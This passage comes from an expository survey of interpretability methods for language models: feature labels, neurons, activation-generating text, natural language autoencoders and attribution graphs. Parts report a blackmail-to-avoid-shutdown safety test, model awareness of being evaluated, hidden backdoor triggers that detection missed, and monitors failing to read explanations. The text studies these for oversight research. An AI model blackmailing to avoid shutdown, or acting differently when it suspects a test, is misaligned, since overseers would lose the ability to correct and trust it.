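Here b is a learned constant. Training adjusts all the directions to make the reconstruction accurate while allowing only a few features to be active at once. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a set of 131,072 features for a model whose activations have 5,120 numbers. Each reconstruction uses about 64 features, and the reconstructions account for 70% of the variation in activations not used in training, so the features miss the other 30%.

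Training uses no information about meaning. It gives each feature only a number and its directions, so someone still has to find out what the feature responds to. As with neurons, researchers collect passages that activate the feature and have a language model describe them. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

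The scores for such labels need a point of comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that when sparse autoencoders were trained on networks with random, untrained connections, the features in many settings got description scores similar to those from trained networks. A random network has learned nothing about the world, but it still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a feature that tracks "Tuesday" is probably easy to find and describe, and the description would be true. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare results like this to a brain-scanning study in which the standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to pictures of people's emotions. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives,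 such as a random network.

### Labels in another language and script

A label like "Olympic athletes" implies that the feature is active whenever a text is about Olympic athletes, however the text is written. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert between them without loss, so the script can change while the words stay the same.

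Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a reworded version of each, and ran them through Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model. The test covered features that were active on both an English sentence and the reworded Russian version, which have only their meaning in common, and whose labels named a topic. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory that many researchers use. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

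| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the forms but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Choosing features by their response to English and Russian favours those languages, so the gap between them and Serbian is an upper limit, as Karne notes. This bias doesn't affect the gap between the two Serbian scripts. But Karne recorded features only at the end of each sentence, so some features counted as inactive may have been active earlier. A more general feature may also have been active in their place.

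Labels from a second language model gave almost the same results, so a better labeller wouldn't have helped much. The feature is narrower than the concept. An accurate label would be something like "Olympic athletes, but less reliably in Serbian and least of all in Cyrillic", and nobody would write that after reading twenty passages in English. This hardly matters for a sports feature, but it is a serious problem if an auditor uses a feature labelled "deception" to detect deception, because the auditor can't tell from the label where the feature stops working.

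### The case for neurons

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported much better results for neurons than Bills and colleagues had found. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, and had AI agents run experiments on its neurons before writing the descriptions. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

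- **Detection.** With only the description to go on, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active, when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Putting in activations that a model had predicted from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Writing.** Using the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

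Distinguishing a neuron's activating text from random text is an easy test. For a neuron that responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado", since few random passages mention any state. The simulation result is more impressive because it depends on predicting the neuron's activation strength word by word, and because it is measured by how much worse the model does without the neuron. However, it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter, because setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

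Other recent work supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide, which removes one reason to train a dictionary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata, who started the 2023 project at OpenAI, puts its equivalent figure at about 1.7%. The two figures come from different models and measures, and Cammarata says the newer one depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Even so, differences in definition are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

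testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that everything depends on which texts Goodfire used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that a model has to pick up from the prompt itself. Karne's results suggest that this is a fair worry, since those features also looked fine on ordinary text. There is some evidence about practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples.

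### Writing text that activates a direction

A corpus search can find only what is in the corpus. If a feature responds to something rare, its top passages may activate it weakly, or for incidental reasons. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write suitable text instead. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. It takes a direction v and produces a text x, which gets this score:

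s(v, x) = the highest cosine similarity between v and the activation at any token of x

The activations come from running the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, normally on the finished text. The MAEM began as a copy of the same model. It first learned from 8 million directions paired with text that activates them. Half of these directions were ordinary activations and half came from a sparse autoencoder. The MAEM was then trained to write text with the score as its reward.

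Activating text is easier to check than a description because anyone can run the model on the text. Checking a description requires a judge or, for natural language autoencoders, a second trained model.

On 486 activations from unseen documents, the best of eight MAEM texts had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025. If that trend continued, the corpus would need around ten more doublings, to 10 billion tokens, to match the MAEM. The MAEM texts also better revealed concepts that researchers had built into a direction. A judge who saw eight of them picked the right concept out of ten options 95.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for passages from the corpus.

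De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 sparse autoencoder features from a dictionary that the MAEM hadn't trained on. For 89% of the features, at least one of eight texts activated the feature, and for about 31%, a text did so more strongly than anything in the 10-million-token corpus. 6.5% stayed inactive through 64 attempts. The failures were mostly rare features and features that depend on position. The MAEM failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of topic features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a direction on its own doesn't contain enough information about the context such features need. If so, other methods that read one direction at a time would struggle with them too.

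MAEM texts activated features more strongly than corpus passages did, but they led to worse descriptions. When a language model described features from MAEM texts, its descriptions covered 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% when it worked from corpus passages. The MAEM is rewarded for the single best match, so it tends to write variations on one theme. For example, it might write eight sentences about Tuesday for a feature for days of the week.

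The MAEM was also unreliable at identifying hidden triggers. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to the model that made it produce certain words after a trigger, and gave the MAEM the direction that detects the trigger. 69% of the texts named the trigger when it was a theme such as Norway or violins, but none did when it was a three-digit code, which someone trying to hide a trigger would presumably prefer.

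### Descriptions that name a correlate

Running the model on a text proves that the text activates the direction but doesn't show which property of the text is responsible. De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that an account of what the direction means can be wrong even when the match is strong. Every method in this section has this limitation, because two properties that always occur together in the texts will get the same score.

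More varied texts can separate many such pairs, as Huang and colleagues did by testing a neuron on other days of the week, but not properties that coincide in every text. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description "active on full stops" would predict its activations perfectly without showing which of these it does. A description can also omit a neuron's effects altogether. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron that makes the model more likely to output "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description doesn't mention the name.

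A feature can also match its description closely but contribute little to the model's output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave the small model GPT-2 sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is Anna. A sparse autoencoder found features that were strongly active when one particular name was the answer. With fifteen of them removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of the sentences. Among these features, the more selective ones tended to have less effect on the answer (a correlation of −0.56), so choosing those with the cleanest descriptions would have selected some of the least important.

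For states such as plans and suspicions, the most likely correlate is the topic of the text. A feature that responds to stories about liars may have no part in the model's own judgement that someone is lying. An experiment by De Schamphelaere and colleagues touches on this, though it had only 21 items. Each prompt combined a neutral sentence with an instruction either to focus on an unrelated topic or just to mention it. If the MAEM's texts reflected what the model was concentrating on, they should have named the topic more often after the instruction to focus, but they named it in 24% of those cases and in 57% of the cases with the instruction just to mention it.

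## Explaining an activation in words that allow it to be rebuilt

A feature's label summarises what activates that feature across many texts. To learn what a model represents at one point in a conversation, a researcher would have to combine the labels of every feature active there. Some researchers have instead trained language models to read a whole activation and describe it in sentences.

In LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt give a model an instruction, such as to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and record its activations during the conversation. A second model receives the activations and a question, such as how the assistant engages the user, and learns to give the right answer, which the researchers know because they chose the instruction. An activation oracle gets broader training of the same kind. Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural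 Language Autoencoders* that it also learns to answer yes-or-no classification questions and to predict the text before or after an activation.

Researchers can plant an instruction in a model, but they can't be sure that it holds a private suspicion they tried to plant, so they have to hope that an oracle trained on known answers also works on unknown ones. The oracle can also guess from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

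Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, don't need known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Researchers can measure how well the second model rebuilds any activation, including one that nobody understands. Unlike the MAEM, which writes passages that activate a direction, an NLA describes what the activation contains. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related method.

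### From numbers to words and back

Both halves of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, begin as copies of the model under study, which stays fixed. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the snippets, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

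Write h for the original activation, z for the verbalizer's text and ĥ(z) for the reconstructor's estimate. Training minimises the average squared error:

loss = E ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

In the released NLAs, both vectors have length 1 after scaling, so the squared error is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. Training has a preparatory stage, followed by a loop:

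1. In the preparatory stage, or warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point. It lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of the snippets, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. The verbalizer then writes several explanations for each activation in a new batch, and the reconstructor turns each one into an estimate.
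3. The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression, which adjusts its connections to bring the estimates closer to the originals.
4. The verbalizer's update uses reinforcement learning, because the error doesn't vary smoothly with a choice of words. Each explanation earns a reward equal to minus its squared error. Explanations that beat the others for the same activation become more likely.
5. The verbalizer also pays a penalty for drifting from the way it wrote after the warm start. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its current probabilities for the next token and the ones it had then. Steps 2 to 5 repeat.

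The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the warm start and the penalty are what keep the output in fluent English.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

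FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of training steps raised the FVE by roughly the same amount.

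### Changing a rhyme by editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work had shown that a smaller Claude model was already considering rhymes at the end of the first line. The NLA's explanation of the activation at that line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus 4.6 was doing the same.

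To test this, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, ĥ(original) and ĥ(edited). The difference between them, Δ, is a direction from "rabbit" to "mouse" in activation space. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

new h = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier work had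 located the planning.

This shows that the reconstructor can turn an edited word into a change that affects the model as expected. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, without inserting any answer. The resulting vector increased the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

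### Measuring a suspicion that nobody can observe

In one safety test, Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Since nobody can observe the model's belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied factors that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly.

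For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random points in the model's responses. A grading model marked the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. They then tried three manipulations:

| Manipulation | Expected effect on awareness | Result |
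|---|---|---|
| Comparing tests with real use | Higher in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, 7 of which had no spoken awareness at all; 4% on internal coding transcripts |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "this is a test" | Higher when added, lower when subtracted | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, but several differences were within the noise |

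The direction in the second manipulation is the average difference between the model's activations on a prompt that says it is being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. Anthropic reports 16% awareness on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes anything. With 50 explanations per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would mark about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the explanations showed less of it than the model's own words did, apparently because the model mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of a long response. Random sampling may not be the best way to choose positions. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in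 *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, chose them by their place in the chat's structure. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the positions gave almost as high a success rate as explaining all of them.

Šekrst and Geld object that the manipulations show only that some state differs between tests and ordinary use. The state might represent that the prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark, and it would still respond to all three manipulations in the same way. Some of the explanations on SWE-bench Verified fit this reading because they included the benchmark's name, and a model could recognise a format without concluding anything about its own situation.

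The steering result is somewhat harder to explain this way, because the prompt stays the same. But the steering direction came from comparing two prompts, and it could easily shift a representation of artificiality too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real conversations with harmful requests, which can look like safety tests, and awareness was low in those. Real requests that look like exam questions would control for format better, although a model could mistake one for a test.

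### Words that identify a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object more generally to using reconstruction as evidence, because an explanation can score well by identifying a state, whether or not it describes what the state does. Suppose an explanation claims that apologetic words such as "sorry" activate a state, and that the state represents a decision to break bad news gently. The first claim may be all that the reconstructor needs to find the right region of activation space. Replacing the second claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might then barely change the score, even though an auditor would mostly care about what the state represents.

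Denamganaï proves a formal version of this. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible explanation with a different one and never merges two into one. Change the verbalizer so that it writes σ(z) instead of z, and change the reconstructor so that it undoes the rule before reading. Its estimate is then

ĥ(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = ĥ(z)

so every reconstruction score stays the same. The rule could swap "trusting" and "suspicious" throughout. The NLA would be just as accurate as before, and a person who read its explanations would get the model's attitude backwards. It is the same symmetry that made it impossible to tell which letter meant wet.

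The warm start breaks this symmetry because training then begins with words in their ordinary meanings. Training could still change those meanings, but this can be tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is evidence against a code based on exact wording. These tests might not detect a consistent swap of meanings, because if "suspicious" had come to mean trusting, its paraphrase "distrustful" might well have done so too. Denamganaï also gave the explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, and it rebuilt the activations as well as the original reconstructor did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better on some explanations, so that pair had apparently developed a few conventions of its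 own.

Even without private conventions, the explanations did little to help monitors tell true accounts from false ones. Denamganaï took about 95 real conversations for each of the two models and, with a language model's help, wrote a short true account of each. Rival accounts differed in one or two details, and monitors had to rank the true account first. The score was the share of the possible improvement over a monitor given shuffled evidence, so 100% means a perfect ranking. For Qwen, monitors scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an account described. Against the rival accounts, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers.

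A monitor that can read the conversation doesn't need an NLA to learn facts like these, so Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations reveal when a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the text alone doesn't settle. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

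The editing experiments are the natural objection to Šekrst and Geld, because changing a descriptive word changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this evidence but attribute it to the steering, since the reconstruction score alone would have been just as high for a wrong word that led to the same region. That seems right, and they recommend a practical test based on it. An auditor can edit the doubtful part of an explanation and compare the reconstructions from before and after. If they are the same, the score does not support that part. If they differ, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the description predicts.

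NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language long before the model used it, often before anything in the prompt pointed to it. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Šekrst and Geld accept the use of explanations as leads, but they worry that for a hidden belief or motive in a real model there are no comparable training examples to find, so researchers may never be able to check the lead independently.

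### Confabulation

An explanation usually includes claims about the text the model has just read, which readers can check against that text, and many of these claims are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims in explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA. About 64% of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details were. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes.

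They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training should have reduced confabulation, but it stayed roughly constant. This is probably because false claims that are nearly right still help the reconstructor. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty moves its estimate in the right direction. Consistent with this, deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim.

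Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as training raised the FVE. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. For one text that gave a singer's real name, the explanation gave three different invented names. Yet the explanations were informative enough that another model, seeing only the explanation, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

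Lek and colleagues think that part of the problem is the demand for a single reconstructed point. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and an explanation correctly reports that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. But the average of left and right is zero, and the lowest expected error for a guess of length 1 is

2 − 2 ‖average of the remaining possibilities‖ = 2

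which is the same as with no explanation at all. The verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" shows that the original was "right". The reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise. In the four-direction example, it favours the correct explanation by about log 2, or one bit, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

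| Model and method | Accuracy of a reader classifying the text from the explanation | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, point reconstruction | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, point reconstruction | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, point reconstruction | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
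| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA is a clear improvement, but most of its claims are still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues say that the new reward could favour false wording. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) addressed accuracy more directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, they used a judge model to reward claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalise those that were verifiably false. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but when they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

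All of these measurements concern the text. Claims about what the model believes or intends might be more accurate than claims about the text, or less accurate, but nobody has a record to check them against. Rewarding an NLA for true claims about the text could even make it harder to use safely. A reader who notices an invented quotation has a reason to distrust the rest of the explanation. Training on checkable facts would remove that warning without necessarily improving the claims that nobody can check.

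### Whether the verbalizer only recovers the text

The opposite worry is that an explanation is accurate but describes only the input. An activation retains a lot of information about the text, so a verbalizer could work out roughly what the text was and then comment on it as any reader could. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two older methods have this problem, one trained on LatentQA and one that needs no training. The questions asked for simple associations, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1, the LatentQA method and a model that saw only the input text both got 64% right, while the untrained method got 38%. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text was about as accurate as the LatentQA method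 on most of the tasks.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on facts about imaginary people, such as their favourite foods. When neither the people nor the facts resembled anything real, both methods got every question wrong, although the fine-tuned model had learned the facts. In the reverse test, only the verbalizer had learned the facts, and it answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the question and method. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but none could have come from knowledge in the model under study. The first result is less conclusive because a linear probe didn't recover much in a similar experiment either, so the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form.

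Torrielli and colleagues tested whether recovering the text could explain the output of NLAs. They used copies of four open models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Each original model had three copies, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The verbalizer had been trained for the original model, without any data from the fine-tuned copies.

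The explanations named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the prompt, and the word of another copy at no more than 2.8%. All three copies were given the same text, so the verbalizer would have written the same thing for each if it had been recovering the text. The differences between the explanations must therefore have come from the models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned copies and gave the result to the verbalizer. This also revealed the secret word for most of the copies.

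That refutes the claim that NLAs can only recover text. It doesn't show how much of a typical explanation comes from the model, since ordinary training may not leave anything as conspicuous as one word that a model has learned to hint at constantly. Bazzani and Mossing tested less artificial information by asking Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations apparently contain conclusions that the model can't easily put into words when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, could infer the same things much more accurately from the text alone, so the advantage of NLAs may shrink as models get better at putting such conclusions into words.

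Bazzani and Mossing had less success using explanations to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 rounds helped. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. But Denamganaï's probe found such information in two other models, so in some cases it is present and the verbalizer leaves it out.

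### Training the model to be readable

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes changing the model under study instead of the verbalizer. The proposal follows an audit of the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, in which Dingeto replaced specific claims in the NLA's explanations with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of these changes noticeably harmed the reconstruction, though this is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In small artificial settings where the content of every activation was known exactly, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs. The reconstructor relied on false wording that an independent reconstructor could make little use of.

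Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors to the model while it trains. Each predictor tries to read a chosen piece of information from an activation, and the training objective becomes

loss = (error in predicting text) + w × (error of the linear predictors)

where w sets how much readability counts. The model therefore learns to store the chosen information in a form that a linear function can read. In the artificial settings, new verbalizers then stated this information correctly almost every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model's ability to predict text hardly suffered. Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. New probes could read the chosen words almost perfectly, but verbalizers stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for a model without RECAP.

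The probes may be more useful than the explanations. When Dingeto edited explanations to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, a probe on the RECAP model still distinguished true claims from false ones well, whereas a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. But someone has to choose the information in advance and supply the correct values during training. This is easy for words that occur in a text, but for a suspicion it would require a record of that suspicion, and researchers turned to NLAs because they had no such record.

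### How much meaning the warm start supplies

Reconstruction alone doesn't determine what the words mean, so their meanings may come largely from the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, altered those summaries and repeated the rest of the training on Qwen2.5-7B.

In the first experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to copy it, but within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning the sentence had disappeared. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, and after 200 rounds only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city. A remark that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, so training removes it.

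In the third, they asked Claude to make every statement in the summaries false:

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

An NLA whose claims are almost all false can therefore reconstruct activations nearly as well as a normal one. This is partly because Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly. Most of the reconstruction seems to depend on the final snippet of an explanation, which describes that last word. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only this snippet, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements were also related to the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn to use.

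Zhang and Turner used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual training data, and even their normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more plausible claims despite its lower FVE of 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to truth, whether it is high or low. Reconstruction may do more to correct false meanings in larger models. So far, the evidence suggests that training easily removes constant biases but does little to correct biases that vary with the text. The summaries come from prompting Claude to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". Any consistent mistake in how Claude imagines other models could survive into the explanations, where it would look like a finding about the model.

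### Models that reason in vectors

Some newer models do part of their reasoning without words. A language model normally turns its final activation into a word and then reads that word back in. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how a method called Coconut instead feeds the activation itself back in as the next input. The model can do this several times before it answers in words. An explanation of these "latent thoughts" would be especially valuable because there is no written reasoning to read.

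An NLA could in principle be trained on latent thoughts, because the loss needs only activations, and Torrielli and colleagues' results show that a verbalizer can work on a modified model it wasn't trained for. Researchers don't seem to have published such a test yet. The warm start would be the difficult part. Claude can summarise the text that leads up to an ordinary activation, but after three latent thoughts the only text is still the question, so its summaries would teach the verbalizer to describe the question.

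The way researchers train these models offers a possible substitute. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how Coconut gradually replaces written steps with latent ones, while a related method, CODI, compresses written reasoning into vectors. Researchers could pair each latent thought with the written step it replaced and use the pairs for the warm start. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison to learn what the vectors contain, but notes that training doesn't supervise the vectors directly, so a vector need not mean the same thing as the step it replaced. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) builds explanation into the model from the start, with one loss for the answer and another for written reasoning. The written reasoning could still describe a plausible way to reach the answer rather than the reasoning encoded in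 the vectors.

Confabulation would also be harder to notice. When an NLA for an ordinary model invents a quotation, a reader can catch it by checking the text. But if an NLA invented an intermediate step in a latent calculation, the reader could check only whether the step was mathematically correct, not whether the model had taken it.

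## Identifying a state by what it does to the output

A researcher can check whether a model has taken a particular step by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes to match. The same experiment can help interpret an internal state. Suppose a model's answers are right for Texas when it has one internal state, and right for California after a researcher replaces that state with another. This is a good reason to interpret the first state as "Texas", even though nobody has compared it with Texas or with a record of what the model was thinking.

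People can identify a language model's state by its effect on the output, at least when they can recognise that effect, because the output consists of words and they already know what those stand for. The weather strings had no such link to the world, so flipping the network's state flipped its prediction without revealing which symbol meant wet.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the model could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. To find out, the team did the following:

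1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a cross-layer transcoder. It has 30 million features, few of them active at once, and it imitates what the neurons contribute to the model's calculation.
2. They ran the Dallas prompt and worked out how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer. The result is an attribution graph.
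3. They labelled the features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped those with related meanings.
4. They changed these groups in the original model and recorded what happened.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Some shortcut reasoning ran alongside these steps. The experiments mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones and made the model name other state capitals. The team also found features for California using a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

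The swap is a stricter test than checking a description against the texts that activate a feature. Such a description predicts only when the feature will be active, so "Texas" could get a perfect score for a feature that the model never uses to find capitals. The swap tests a prediction about the answer, and the team had fixed their labels before they measured any effects. The prediction is also very specific. Random damage might well stop the model from outputting "Austin", but it would hardly ever make it output the capital of California. Šekrst and Geld treat the case as the best available standard because the check doesn't depend on the explanation, so a wrong explanation could have failed.

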